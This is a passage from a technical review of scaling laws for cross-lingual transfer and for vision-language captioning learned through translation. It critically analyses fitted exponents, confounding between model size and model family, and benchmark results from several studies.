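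Here D is the total amount of data, p_i is the family's share of it, and g_i sets how strongly that share affects the family's loss. The estimates of g_i ranged from 0.068 for Germanic languages to 0.131 for Indic ones, so halving a family's share would raise its loss by 4.8% for Germanic and 9.5% for Indic. These percentages did not change with model size or the amount of data. In this law, as in Fernandes's law for translation, the mixture can change the level of the loss but not the exponents for model size and data.

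The law also assumes that a family's loss does not depend on which other families share the training data. To test this, He and colleagues fixed the share of Romance languages and varied the shares of Germanic and Slavic ones. The Romance loss barely changed. But the shares have to add up to 100%, so the test replaced one family with the other. The Romance loss should stay steady whether Germanic and Slavic text help equally or not at all.

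In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the replacement matters. They trained two models with 684 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, half of them Chinese. Nearly all the rest was Spanish for one model and Japanese for the other. He's law predicts the same Chinese loss for both, since neither language is in the Chinese family, but the model trained with Japanese had a clearly lower loss. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the many words that Chinese and Japanese share. When they fixed Chinese at 5% of the data and varied the balance between Japanese and Spanish, He's law explained none of the variation in Chinese loss.

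Their own law explained 93%. It replaces the family's share with the sum of all languages' shares, each weighted by how much that language helps. They base the weights on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. A language's credit is the average drop in loss from adding it to every possible combination of the others. Measuring this directly for ten languages would take 1,023 training runs, so they approximate it from a single run with a small model.

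Longpre and colleagues also found transfer across language families. They compared models trained on two languages with models trained on one, and scored how much the second language helped or interfered, with zero meaning no effect. A shared script and a shared family each improved the score, and the script had the larger effect. But pairs with the same script still averaged −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39, so a second language more often interfered than helped.

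A scaling law that describes transfer between languages better does not necessarily choose a better training mixture. Cao and colleagues used several laws to set the shares of ten languages in the training data, then trained a 243-million-parameter model on each mixture. The mixture from their own law gave the lowest total loss, 24.11. Equal shares gave 24.44, which was better than the mixtures from He's law (24.75) and Longpre's (25.35). Cao and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and the people who developed those methods might have got better results with them.

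The studies seem to disagree about whether transfer depends on model size. Longpre and colleagues found that larger models gained a little more from helpful languages and suffered much less from interference. In the scaling law from He and colleagues, giving a language family less data raises its loss by the same percentage at every model size. Cao and colleagues found almost the same pattern of transfer in models with 50 million and 243 million parameters, with a correlation of 0.989 across pairs of different languages. But the correlation would stay high even if every language helped twice as much in the larger model, so transfer could still grow with size.

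## The experiment on captioning learned through translation

In the experiments on new languages, researchers always trained a model on some text in the language they later tested. Spravil and colleagues tested a harder kind of transfer. They trained models to caption pictures in English and German and to translate from English into five languages, then measured the loss on Spanish and Chinese captions. The training data contained no captions in either language.

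The first version of the paper, from March 2025, called the models Florenz and concluded that model size was the most important factor in this kind of transfer. Spravil and colleagues presented a revised version at the AAAI conference in January 2026, with a different formula and a much weaker claim about size. Both versions appear to use the same training runs.

### Translations into five languages, captions in two

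The group started from CC12M, a collection of web images of which about 10 million were still available. They paired each image with machine-written English descriptions and translated these into German with another model, which gave 32 million captions. For translation, they took English sentences paired with German, French, Spanish, Russian or Chinese ones from CCMatrix, a collection of parallel text from the web. They matched these sentences to the images using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, which gave 105 million translation pairs.

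The models therefore received images while learning to write Spanish and Chinese, even though an English sentence already supplied the content. *Scaling laws of emergent multilingualism in vision-language models*, a summary from the Lamarr Institute, where Behnke is a principal investigator, calls the translation data purely text-based, which makes the step from translation to captioning sound larger than it was.

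During training, the group drew equally from seven task-language pairs, two for captioning and five for translation. A run of 10 million samples therefore contained about 2.9 million captions and 7.1 million translations, and the proportions were the same in every run. The Lamarr Institute lists the amount of translation data among the factors that decide whether captioning emerges, but the group varied only the total number of samples, so it could not separate the effect of more translations from the effect of more English and German captions.

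The group measured loss on three test sets, all built from 4,400 CC12M images:

| Test set | Task-language pairs | Examples | Pairs included in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen captioning | Captions in English and German | 4,400 and 3,100 | Yes |
| Seen translation | English to Spanish and English to Chinese | 4,100 and 3,800 | Yes |
| Unseen captioning | Captions in Spanish and Chinese | 4,400 and 3,500 | No |

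"Seen" means that training included the task-language pair, not the test examples. Seen and unseen captioning also differ in language, so the gap between their losses does not measure how much the missing captions raised the loss. The group would have needed a comparison model trained on Spanish and Chinese captions to measure that.

### Four models from two families

The group adapted the two smaller models (0.4 and 1.0 billion parameters) from Florence-2, an encoder-decoder model for images and text. It gave their decoders new embeddings to fit the 256,000-token vocabulary of Gemma-2, a family of language models. The two larger models (3.5 and 11.2 billion parameters) combine Florence-2's encoder with a Gemma-2 decoder. The group inserted cross-attention layers, which pass the encoder's output to the decoder, and set their initial weight to zero.

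In the two larger models, the group froze the image encoder and Gemma-2's own layers and trained only the embeddings, the output layer, the inserted layers and the part of the encoder that combines the picture with the task instruction. Going from 1.0 to 3.5 billion parameters therefore also changes the decoder, its earlier training and the share of the network that is trained.

The 16 runs used four training lengths, from 500 to 10,000 steps of 1,024 samples, so each run saw between 0.5 million and 10 million samples. The group cut texts off at 128 tokens, so the longest runs covered at most 1.3 billion tokens of output. Shukor's captioning experiments went up to 400 billion tokens, counting images as well as text. All 16 runs used the same peak learning rate and the same warm-up of 100 steps, which is a fifth of the shortest run but 1% of the longest. Porian's text experiments showed that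 shared settings like these can distort an exponent, and nobody has checked whether they did so here.

### Loss and compute

The group estimated the compute for each run as

C = S × F × (1 + P_t/P)

where S is the number of samples, F is the number of multiply-accumulate operations needed to process one sample, and P_t/P is the share of parameters that training updates. The formula counts the work of learning as at most equal to the work of processing the sample, whereas the usual estimate of 6ND counts it as twice as much. This affects the multiplier of a fitted law much more than its slope.

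They then fitted a power law to the Pareto frontier, meaning the runs that no cheaper run had beaten. With C in billions of operations, the results were:

| Test set | Fitted law | R² | Fall in loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen captioning | 26.53 × C^−0.15 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Seen translation | 105.29 × C^−0.18 | 0.95 | 34% |
| Unseen captioning | 72.76 × C^−0.15 | 0.87 | 29% |

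The loss on Spanish and Chinese captions thus fell about as fast as the loss on English and German ones, although the models were never trained to write captions in Spanish or Chinese. But the points are more scattered for unseen captioning, and using only the runs on the frontier makes all three fits look tidier than the full set of runs. The loss on a frontier can only fall as compute rises, because the selection removes every run that had a higher loss than a run with less compute.

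The frontier also crosses from one model family to the other. A small model trained on 10 million samples uses much less compute than a large one, so only the Gemma-2 models can supply the points at the highest budgets. Some of the improvement attributed to compute may come from switching to a decoder that was already better at Spanish and Chinese. This calls for caution because *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* reports that compute laws for vision-language models do not generalise across families.

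The slopes are also much steeper than the 0.061 that Shukor's group found for captions. Neither formula includes a floor, and Spravil's runs cover only a short period after major changes to the models, when the loss probably falls unusually fast.

### Size, samples and initial loss

The second law uses all 16 runs and separates the effects of size and data:

L = k × P^a × S^b × T^c

P is the total number of parameters and S is the number of training samples. T is the model's loss before this training, averaged over the Spanish and Chinese captions and translations. The group uses T to measure how multilingual a model already is, and reports that leaving T out had biased the results.

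| Test set | k | Exponent for P | Exponent for S | Exponent for T | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen captioning | 91.39 | −0.11 | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Seen translation | 141.14 | −0.08 | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Unseen captioning | 12.47 | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

With these exponents, 1% more parameters lowers the loss on seen captions by about 0.11%, and 1% more samples lowers it by about 0.15%.

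To compare the three inputs, the group also calculated standardised coefficients, which depend on how widely each input varied in the experiment. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test set | Size | Samples | Initial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen captioning | −0.59 (−0.79 to −0.38) | −0.72 (−0.80 to −0.63) | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.31) |
| Seen translation | −0.36 (−0.74 to 0.03) | −0.73 (−0.89 to −0.57) | 0.29 (−0.09 to 0.68) |
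| Unseen captioning | −0.41 (−0.69 to −0.12) | −0.23 (−0.35 to −0.11) | 0.57 (0.29 to 0.85) |

For seen captioning, both size and samples clearly lowered the loss. The coefficient for samples is larger by 0.13, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.35, so it is unclear from this experiment which mattered more. Spravil and colleagues compare this result with Zheng's finding on learning a new language. The captioning result is only weak evidence that size and samples matter equally, because the interval is also consistent with samples mattering about twice as much as size, or with size mattering slightly more.

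For translation, only the effect of samples is clearly different from zero. The group expected larger and more multilingual models to translate better, and suggests that the formula may need separate terms for the encoder and decoder, as Ghorbani's does. A simpler explanation for the missing size effect is that, once T is in the formula, the regression cannot separate the effect of the larger models' size from that of their lower initial loss. Larger models clearly did have a lower translation loss. In the first version, which left out T, the size exponent for translation was −0.15 (interval −0.19 to −0.11).

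For unseen captioning, size, initial loss and samples all have effects clearly different from zero. The coefficient for initial loss is 0.34 larger than that for samples, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.65. The group could not tell whether size matters more or less than initial loss (a difference of 0.16, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.72) or samples (0.18 in favour of size, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.48).

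Extra training helped relatively little with unseen captioning. Over the full 20-fold range of samples, the fitted loss falls by only 11% for that task, compared with 43% for translation and 36% for seen captioning. Without a few opening words in Spanish or Chinese, the models wrote in English or German. The loss does not reflect this problem because it measures how well a model predicts each next token when given the correct caption up to that point.

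### Why the size exponent fell by more than half

The first version used the same kind of law without T. Its exponents for unseen captioning were −0.16 for model size (interval −0.19 to −0.13) and −0.04 for samples (−0.08 to −0.01), so the group called model size the most important factor. Adding T changed the size exponent from −0.16 to −0.07 but left the sample exponent unchanged.

| Test set | Size exponent without T | Size exponent with T | Samples exponent in both versions |
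|---|---|---|---|
| Seen captioning | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Seen translation | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.19 |
| Unseen captioning | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.04 |

Doubling a model's size lowers the loss on unseen captions by about 10% under the first law and about 5% under the second. Halving that loss by increasing size alone would take a model roughly 76 times larger under the first law and 20,000 times larger under the second.

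The reason is that T takes only two values. It is 10.44 for both Florence-2 models and 6.02 for both Gemma-2 models, and the Gemma-2 models are also the larger pair. Fitting a line to the logarithms of P and T for the four models shows that a 1% larger model has, on average, an initial loss about 0.20% lower. A formula without T attributes this advantage to size. The size exponent for unseen captioning then becomes

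−0.07 − 0.20 × 0.44 = −0.16

which is the figure in the first version. The same calculation gives −0.14 for translation and −0.13 for seen captioning, both within 0.01 of the first version's exponents. The exponents for samples did not change because every model trained for the same four lengths, so the number of samples was unrelated to size or family.

Under the revised law, about half of the improvement on unseen captions comes from the change of family. From the smallest model to the largest, a 28-fold increase in size lowers the fitted loss by 21%, and the drop in T from 10.44 to 6.02 lowers it by another 21%. On seen captions, the same increase in size lowers the loss by 31%, and the change of family lowers it by only 5%. A decoder's earlier knowledge of Spanish and Chinese would plausibly matter most where training supplies no captions in those languages, but this experiment can't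 show that such knowledge was the cause.

### What the initial loss stands for

T takes only two values, so it works as a label for the model family. Replacing 10.44 and 6.02 with any other two numbers would change T's exponent and the constant k, but the law would fit equally well, with the same exponents for size and samples. T therefore stands for everything that differs between the families, including the decoder's design, its earlier training and whether its layers were frozen.

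T is also a questionable measure of how multilingual the models were. A model that gave every token in the 256,000-token vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 12.45, so the Florence-2 models, at 10.44, began only a little better than random guessing. Their new embeddings probably account for some of that high loss. The Gemma-2 models kept their own embeddings, but their inserted layers started with a weight of zero, so their decoders could not yet use the picture or the English sentence. For these models, T measured only how well they predicted Spanish and Chinese text without either.

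The overlap between size and family also explains why the effect of size is so uncertain. Across the four models, the logarithms of P and T have a correlation of −0.91. In a regression, a correlation this strong multiplies the standard error for size by 1/√(1 − 0.91²), or about 2.4. On all three test sets, the published intervals for size are about 2.4 times as wide as those for samples.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. They treat the 16 runs as independent, but each model accounts for four of them, and any peculiarity of a model affects all four. The law uses a constant and two exponents to describe the differences between four models, so the only comparison that could reveal a poor fit is whether size helps as much between the two Florence-2 models as between the two Gemma-2 models. High R² values are therefore weak evidence that the law would hold for a fifth model. Separating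 the effect of size from that of model family would require models of similar size with different initial losses, such as several 1-billion-parameter models whose decoders had learned different amounts of Spanish and Chinese.

### Two forecasts for a 30-billion-parameter model

Both versions forecast the loss of a 30-billion-parameter model, nearly three times the size of the largest in the experiment, after 10 million samples. The second version's forecast is lower on every test set, but it assumes an initial loss of 3.0, half that of the Gemma-2 models. The last column below uses the second version's exponents to convert its forecasts to the Gemma-2 models' actual initial loss. The brackets contain 95% prediction intervals.

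| Test set | First version, without T | AAAI version, T = 3.0 | AAAI version converted to T = 6.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen captioning | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.81) | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.80) | 0.76 |
| Seen translation | 1.35 (1.06 to 1.71) | 1.18 (0.89 to 1.57) | 1.47 |
| Unseen captioning | 2.31 (1.93 to 2.76) | 1.92 (1.65 to 2.23) | 2.61 |

For a larger Gemma-2 model, the revised law therefore gives a more pessimistic forecast than the first on all three test sets. The forecast for unseen captioning looks better only because the hypothetical model starts out more multilingual. Increasing the model's size from 11.2 to 30 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by 7%, while reducing T from 6.02 to 3.0 lowers it by 26%.

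The runs provide no direct evidence for that 26%. They cover only two values of T, and a curve of almost any shape can pass through two points, so they cannot show that loss follows a power of T. If the logarithm of the loss changed in proportion to T instead of the logarithm of T, the law would fit all 16 runs equally well, but it would forecast a loss on unseen captions of about 2.2, close to the top of the published interval, instead of 1.92. That interval allows for scatter around the chosen formula, but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

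## Whether the captioning result contradicts the cross-lingual result

The published numbers do not establish that Spravil and colleagues' result for English and German captions contradicts Zheng and colleagues' study of English models learning Chinese. Spravil and colleagues claim a contradiction in the AAAI version of their paper. By their account, Zheng and colleagues found that model size matters more than dataset size in this kind of training, whereas in captioning neither clearly mattered more. But the two groups compared different things, and their results look much alike when both are converted into elasticities.

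### Two different comparisons

Zheng and colleagues compared training a Chinese model from scratch with continuing to train an English model on Chinese text. Under their fitted law, the best model for a budget of 10^21 operations is larger and trained on less Chinese text when training starts from English. This describes how English training shifts the best split of compute between model size and data. It could be true even if extra data lowered the loss more than extra parameters did in both cases. The paper's introduction says that continued training favours larger models "compared to training from scratch". A later summary box could confuse readers because it omits this comparison and says only that a larger model is preferable to a larger dataset.

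Spravil and colleagues used standardised coefficients to rank the effects of model size and sample count within a single set of captioning runs. They started every model from Florence-2 or Gemma-2 and trained none from scratch, so they could not measure whether pre-training shifts the best split between size and samples. To contradict Zheng's claim that pre-training increases the best model size, a study would have to find that it leaves the best size for captioning unchanged or makes it smaller.

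The contrast also depends on the test set, since it comes from captions in English and German, for which the models had training examples. For captions in Spanish and Chinese, where the models had to rely on transfer, the coefficient for size is larger by 0.18, although the interval includes zero.

### What 16 runs can rule out

The lack of a clear difference between size and samples on English and German captions does not show that both matter equally. To show that, Spravil and colleagues would have had to choose the largest difference they considered negligible and find that the whole 95% interval for the difference lay within that margin. Their interval runs from −0.09 to 0.35, which would extend far beyond a margin of 0.1.

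Training the same four models for additional lengths of time would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from size: the interval is about ±0.21 for size and ±0.09 for samples, which combine to ±0.22 for the difference. Using four models from one family would have separated the effect of size from that of family and, with the same scatter, given an interval of about ±0.12 for the difference. That is still too wide for a margin of 0.1, so a convincing test of equality needs more models.

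### A law with no best split

The captioning law multiplies the effects of model size P, samples S and initial loss T, so it has no best split of compute between model size and samples. If compute is proportional to P × S, then for a fixed compute budget and a given T, the loss is proportional to P^(β1−β2), where β1 and β2 are the exponents for P and S.

| Test set | β1 − β2 | What the law favours | Change in loss with a model one tenth the size and ten times the samples |
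|---|---|---|---|
| Seen captioning | +0.04 | Data without limit | 9% lower |
| Seen translation | +0.11 | Data without limit | 22% lower |
| Unseen captioning | −0.03 | Size without limit | 7% higher |

Taken literally, the law makes absurd predictions. The largest run trained 11.2 billion parameters on about 10 million samples. With the same P × S and T, the law predicts a 31% lower loss than for that run on seen captions for a model with 1.1 million parameters and 100 billion samples. On unseen captions, it predicts a 24% lower loss for a model with 112 trillion parameters and 1,000 samples, which is less than one training batch. The sign of β1 − β2 is also uncertain in both cases. A rough conversion of the published intervals puts the difference between about 0 and 0.08 for seen captions, and between −0.08 and 0.02 for unseen ones.

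Under Hoffmann's law, model size and data have equal elasticities when compute is split optimally between them, so similar elasticities may mean only that the researchers chose model sizes and amounts of data near that split. Finding that size and samples matter about equally for captions would therefore be consistent with how text scales.

Two runs allow a rough check of how much the split between model size and training matters. In the first version of the paper, Spravil and colleagues also trained their 0.4-billion-parameter model for 100,000 steps, so its P × S was only 14% larger than that of the 3.5-billion-parameter model after 10,000 steps. They then fine-tuned both and scored their captions with CIDEr. On XM3600, which has captions in 36 languages, the small model did slightly better in English (78.3 against 77.7) and German (39.3 against 38.2). It did slightly worse on COCO (140.3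 against 141.6) and clearly worse on German captions from another benchmark, Multi30K (79.2 against 84.5). In the four languages that had no captions before fine-tuning, it averaged 42.0 against 43.7. On most of these tests, then, the small model scored about the same after ten times as many steps as a model almost nine times its size. But the models also came from different families, and the small one went through its data about ten times, so this is only a hint that the optimum is broad.

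### The elasticities side by side

Zheng's law for continued training can be evaluated at 1 billion parameters and 20 billion Chinese tokens. The size penalty is 420/N^0.40, or 0.106, and the data penalty is 433.3/(D^0.20 × N^0.08), or 0.719. Adding the floor of 1.55 gives a loss of 2.37. Model size appears in both penalties, so the elasticities are

Size: (0.40 × 0.106 + 0.08 × 0.719)/2.37 = 0.042

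Data: (0.20 × 0.719)/2.37 = 0.061

In the table, the three rows for text describe this same point. The captioning law has the same elasticities everywhere.

| Training and test | Size | Data | Data divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from scratch, Hoffmann's law | 0.048 | 0.054 | 1.1 |
| Chinese from scratch, Zheng's law | 0.019 | 0.078 | 4.2 |
| Chinese after English, Zheng's law | 0.042 | 0.061 | 1.4 |
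| Seen captioning | 0.11 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| Seen translation | 0.08 | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| Unseen captioning | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.6 |

A 1% increase in data lowers the loss about 1.4 times as much as a 1% increase in parameters, both for Chinese learned after English and for seen captions. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, data has 1.2 times the effect of size on Chinese for a model with 50 million parameters and 1.6 times for one with 5.5 billion, the two ends of Zheng's range. A model with 1 billion parameters would need about 700 billion Chinese tokens before size had the larger effect.

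These figures are only indicative, because Zheng's published constants get the main result backwards here too. They give a loss of 2.37 after training on English and 2.24 from scratch, whereas the curves that Zheng and colleagues fitted to the lowest measured losses give about 2.24 and 2.32 for the same compute. Rounding cannot reverse the order of the two elasticities, since any exponents that round to the published values give a ratio between 1.2 and 1.7. But a fit with this error may have other faults that affect the ratio.

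### Different stages of training

Zheng's largest model trained on 110 billion Chinese tokens, while the longest captioning runs covered at most 1.3 billion tokens of output. Zheng and colleagues always used 20 tokens per parameter, while the captioning runs used between 0.006 and about 3. After 1.3 billion tokens, Zheng's largest model was still in its warm-up, the first 5% of training.

Less training should make data look more important relative to model size. If Zheng's law held this early in training, a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.3 billion Chinese tokens would have elasticities of 0.049 for size and 0.086 for data, a data-to-size ratio of 1.8. A short captioning study could therefore find a larger relative effect of data than Zheng's study did, even if captions and Chinese text followed the same law.

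The models also had different things to learn. Chinese was largely new to Zheng's English models, but Florence-2 could already describe pictures in English. Its smaller version scored 132.9 on COCO before Spravil and colleagues changed it. Their training had to adapt this skill to new embeddings or a new decoder, so the English half of the test measures that adaptation, which is quite unlike learning a new language.

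### What else changed with size

Zheng's larger models had also read more English, and research on other kinds of continued training suggests that this could matter a lot. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments on reusing trained models. In some, they first trained a model on D_1 tokens of web text and then on D_2 tokens of code or mathematics. The loss followed

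L = A × D_1^(−α_1) × D_2^(−α_2 + α_3 log D_1) + E

More web text gave the model a better start but made each further increase in code or mathematics less effective. Leaving out this interaction raised the prediction error by a third for code and by four fifths for mathematics.

In Zheng's experiment, D_1 was always 20N. If we ignore the interaction and substitute 20N for D_1, the first part of this law becomes a constant divided by N^α_1 × D_2^α_2. This has the same form as Zheng's data penalty, with α_1 in place of γ. The exponent γ is meant to capture how much better larger models use Chinese text, but it could be positive even if larger models were no better at transferring what they had learned and had simply been trained on more English. Liew and Kato did not study new languages, so their results show only that this explanation is possible.

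Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, separated the two factors for models that knew English and Arabic and were learning French. They used four sizes, from 241 million to 8.1 billion parameters, with 15, 31 or 279 tokens of earlier training per parameter. They fitted several laws to the runs with 15 and 31 tokens per parameter and predicted the French loss at 279. The best law, which let earlier training change both the loss floor and the exponent for French data, had an average error of 0.7%, compared with 3.4% for a law that ignored earlier training. The law therefore needs to account for earlier training separately. However, none of the laws they tried included a term like γ, so it is still unknown whether larger models would transfer more after the same amount of English.

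The revised captioning law includes T, which partly corrects for the overlap between size and model family. Zheng's law has no such correction, so comparing the two laws sets a partly corrected size effect against an uncorrected one. Without T, the captioning law favours size on unseen captions even more than Zheng's law does.

### The case for a real difference

The two tasks may still differ, and the best reason to expect this is that earlier training on text may help much less with captions than with a new language. Liew and colleagues trained a language model on text for various lengths of time, added a pretrained image encoder and continued training on captions alone. At a given number of caption tokens, the caption loss was almost the same however long the model had trained on text. In their fit, a text token was worth 1.3% of a caption token, so 30 billion text tokens would equal about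 400 million caption tokens. In Zheng's experiment, by contrast, starting from a model trained on English saved 25% to 50% of the compute.

If continued training favours larger models because they carry over more knowledge, larger models should have less of an advantage when little of that knowledge is useful. The best split for captioning would then be close to the best split from scratch, and Zheng's result would not apply to captioning. Liew and colleagues also found that adding separate penalties for model size and data described the caption loss well for models of up to 3.5 billion parameters. In their law, the benefit of seeing more captions does not grow with model size.

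This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the captions were short alt-texts, the labels that websites attach to images, while Spravil and colleagues used machine-written descriptions that are closer to ordinary prose. This difference could matter because text transferred very well to documents that mix text and images, where a text token was worth 1.34 of the new tokens. Second, the 1.3% estimate came mainly from models with 300 million parameters, so it does not show whether transfer increases with model size.

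The best split of compute between model size and data can differ between kinds of data. Khandelwal and colleagues found an even split for text and images, but for audio they found that the best model size grows as C^0.62 and the best amount of data as C^0.38. Tong and colleagues found that the best split for image generation favors data. These models were trained from scratch, and neither result is for captions alone, so the results make a different split for captioning plausible but don't show that there is one.

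### A fair test

A fair test would train one family of text models, in about five sizes, on the same three amounts of English, so that size and amount of earlier training vary independently. Goffinet and colleagues came close to this in part of their grid, where a model with 517 million parameters had been trained on about 144 billion tokens and one with 8.1 billion parameters on about 122 billion.

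Each model would then continue training on Chinese text, English captions or Chinese captions. The experiment needs the Chinese captions because Chinese text and English captions differ in both language and type of input. All models should have the same vocabulary, image encoder and share of trainable parameters. For each dataset, the researchers would also need to train models of every size without the English stage.

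At each compute budget, researchers would train models of several sizes, giving each as much data as the budget allows, and fit a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of size. The parabola's lowest point gives the best size, without requiring a choice between an additive and a multiplicative law. The sizes tested must include some below and some above that point. Chen and colleagues used this method with operations per token in place of parameter count, which would also account for the compute that frozen layers and large vocabularies actually use. Wu and colleagues checked their results with a second method, which used the lowest loss that any training curve reached at each budget.

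The learning rate can follow the schedule that Liew and Kato used, which stays constant for most of the run and falls only at the end. Researchers can then branch off from one long run to get the final losses of several shorter ones. The design needs 45 long continued runs and 15 from scratch. Five lengths for each run would give 300 losses, fewer than half the 774 experiments that Longpre and colleagues ran.

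The result may also depend on whether the compute total includes the English training. Zheng and colleagues counted only the compute spent on Chinese. Akimoto, Miyagawa and Oyamada (2024), in *M^3 Scaling Law*, trained models on English together with Japanese, Indonesian or Swahili, and counted every stage toward one total. A fair test should report results under both methods, since counting the English stage adds more compute to runs that start from larger models. It should also repeat some runs with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary, which Akimoto and colleagues lacked the resources to do.

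Researchers should test any law fitted to the results separately on the largest models and the longest runs. Hoffmann's formula failed on the largest models in Longpre and colleagues' multilingual runs, but its overall R² of 0.64 did not show this.

The relevant ratio is the best model size after pretraining on English divided by the best size when training from scratch, at the same compute budget. Zheng's constants give a ratio of about 1.8 for Chinese text at 10^21 operations. If the new runs gave a ratio clearly above 1 for Chinese text and close to 1 for captions, and the difference exceeded the uncertainty, the two tasks would differ. If both ratios were similar and above 1, Zheng's finding would carry over to captioning.

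## How much task-specific supervision scale can replace

A model can have a fairly low loss on Spanish captions and still fail to caption a picture in Spanish. Spravil and colleagues trained models on Spanish translations but not on Spanish captions. These models wrote their captions in English or German unless someone supplied the first few words.

### Captions in the wrong language

The group could get captions in the right language by starting each one with a short prefix, such as "La photo montre" for French.

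This failure can have little effect on the average loss. Suppose, for example, a model gives the first token of a Spanish caption a probability of one in a thousand. The loss on that token is 6.9, but it adds only 0.07 to the average over a 100-token caption. When the model writes its own caption, however, it will almost always start in another language and continue in it.

The group scored the captions with CIDEr, which counts sequences of one to four words and gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the whole set of pictures, so "a picture of" counts for much less than "red fire engine". For sequences of n words, it represents each caption as a list of weighted counts, g_n, and measures how similar the model's caption c is to each of the m human captions of the same picture, s_j:

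CIDEr_n(c) = (1/m) × Σ_j [g_n(c) · g_n(s_j)] / [|g_n(c)| × |g_n(s_j)|]

The final score is the average over the four lengths, multiplied by a constant that lets good systems score above 100. The usual version also penalises captions that are longer or shorter than the human ones. An accurate caption in the wrong language shares almost no words with the human captions, so it scores close to zero.

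The table gives CIDEr scores on XM3600. The "unseen" columns average the scores for French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, for which the original training contained no captions. The last column in each group gives the scores after fine-tuning on captions in every language.

| Parameters | Unseen, no prefix | Unseen, prefix | Unseen, fine-tuned | German, prefix | German, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
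| 0.4 billion | 0.8 | 1.7 | 40.0 | 18.9 | 38.6 |
| 1.0 billion | 0.8 | 5.6 | 44.7 | 20.0 | 41.2 |
| 3.5 billion | 0.8 | 24.1 | 43.7 | 20.6 | 38.2 |
| 11.2 billion | 0.9 | 26.6 | 46.3 | 20.1 | 39.4 |

Making the model 28 times larger had almost no effect without a prefix. With a prefix, the score rose from 1.7 to 26.6, but most of the increase came between 1.0 and 3.5 billion parameters. The models switch from Florence-2's decoder to the more multilingual Gemma-2 in that range, so the increase may be due more to the decoder than to size.

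The prefix also raised the largest model's English score from 24.3 to 39.3, although the model could already caption in English, so it must do more than select the language. It may also prompt a style closer to the human captions.

### What fine-tuning added

The fine-tuning data contained 166,000 images with 1.6 million captions. Where a caption was missing in one of the languages, the group had supplied it by machine translation. Fine-tuning used 1.28 million samples, about an eighth as many as the longest original runs. Afterward, the models no longer needed a prefix. The largest scored 46.3 on the four languages, compared with 46.6 for Google's Gemma-3-12B and 50.5 for Mistral's Pixtral-12B.

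After fine-tuning, the smallest model scored 40.0, compared with 26.6 for the largest model with a prefix alone. A modest amount of captioning data therefore helped more than a 28-fold increase in size. But fine-tuning also introduced new caption styles and sharper images, and it roughly doubled the German scores even though the models had trained on German captions from the start.

German therefore gives a rough idea of how much fine-tuning helps when a model has already trained on captions in the language. With a prefix, the largest model reached 51% of its fine-tuned score in German and 57% in the unseen languages, so the missing captions may explain little of its remaining shortfall. The smallest model reached 49% in German but only 4% in the unseen languages. The larger models, with their more multilingual decoder, seem to have made up for much of the missing supervision, as long as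 they were given the first few words.

A developer without captions in a language can also generate captions in English and translate them. Spravil and colleagues built such a system from an English captioning model and a translation model, with about 6 billion parameters in total. It scored 45.1 on the four languages, close to the score of their best fine-tuned model. They conclude that scale reduces the need for examples of each task in each language but does not remove it.

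### How well the loss predicted scores

The group also fitted power laws relating the loss on its own test sets to the fine-tuned models' benchmark scores. The R² values vary widely:

| Benchmark | Task | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CoMMuTE | Resolving ambiguous words, English to German | 1.00 |
| CoMMuTE | Translation, English to German | 0.97 |
| Multi30K | Translation, English to German | 0.95 |
| Multi30K | Captions in German | 0.91 |
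| Multi30K | Translation, English to French | 0.73 |
| XM3600 | Captions in English | 0.70 |
| XM3600 | Captions in the four unseen languages | 0.52 |
| Multi30K | Captions in English | 0.26 |
| COCO | Captions in English | 0.22 |
| XM3600 | Captions in German | 0.03 |

Each fit has only four points, one per model, so R² must exceed about 0.90 to be significant at the 5% level. The R² for unseen languages is only 0.52. Spravil and colleagues still consider the loss a decent predictor there, but they warn that they have few measurements. They suggest that some fits are weak because scores had stopped improving. On COCO, for example, all four models scored between 138 and 143. Isik's translation experiments showed a similar problem, with BLEU sometimes falling as the loss improved.

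### How much text can stand in for captions

Liew and colleagues found that earlier training on text barely helps with captions, and they also measured how much other kinds of data help one another. For captions, they used alt-texts that they had rewritten to improve quality.

Their law separates two effects of new data. Each token teaches the model something general, and a change in the mixture also makes the model specialise in the new data at the expense of the old. They call the second effect a distribution shift. For captions, the law is

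L = L_0 + A/D_base^α − B × ρ(R) × Φ(D_c)

D_base = w × D_p + [R + w × (1 − R)] × D_c

D_p is the number of text tokens before captions are added to training, D_c is the number of tokens after that point, and R is the share of captions among the later tokens. The exchange rate w is the number of caption tokens that one text token is worth. If w were 1, a text token would improve captioning as much as a caption token does, and if w were 0, it would not improve captioning at all.

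The last term describes the shift, which can lower the caption loss by at most B:

ρ(R) = kR/(kR + 1 − R)

Φ(D_c) = 1 − [1 + (kR + 1 − R) × D_c/τ]^(−β)

The first factor, ρ, rises from 0 to 1 as the share of captions grows, and k sets how strongly captions compete with text. The second factor, Φ, rises from 0 towards 1 as training on the new mixture continues, at a speed set by τ and β. The shift is added to text loss because specialising in captions makes the model worse at text.

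The fitted exchange rates were very uneven:

| Loss being measured | Token from another source | Value in tokens of the measured kind |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | Text | 0.013 |
| Captions | Document containing images | about 0.18 |
| Documents containing images | Text | 1.34 |
| Text | Caption | 0.438 |
| Text | Document containing images | 0.765 |

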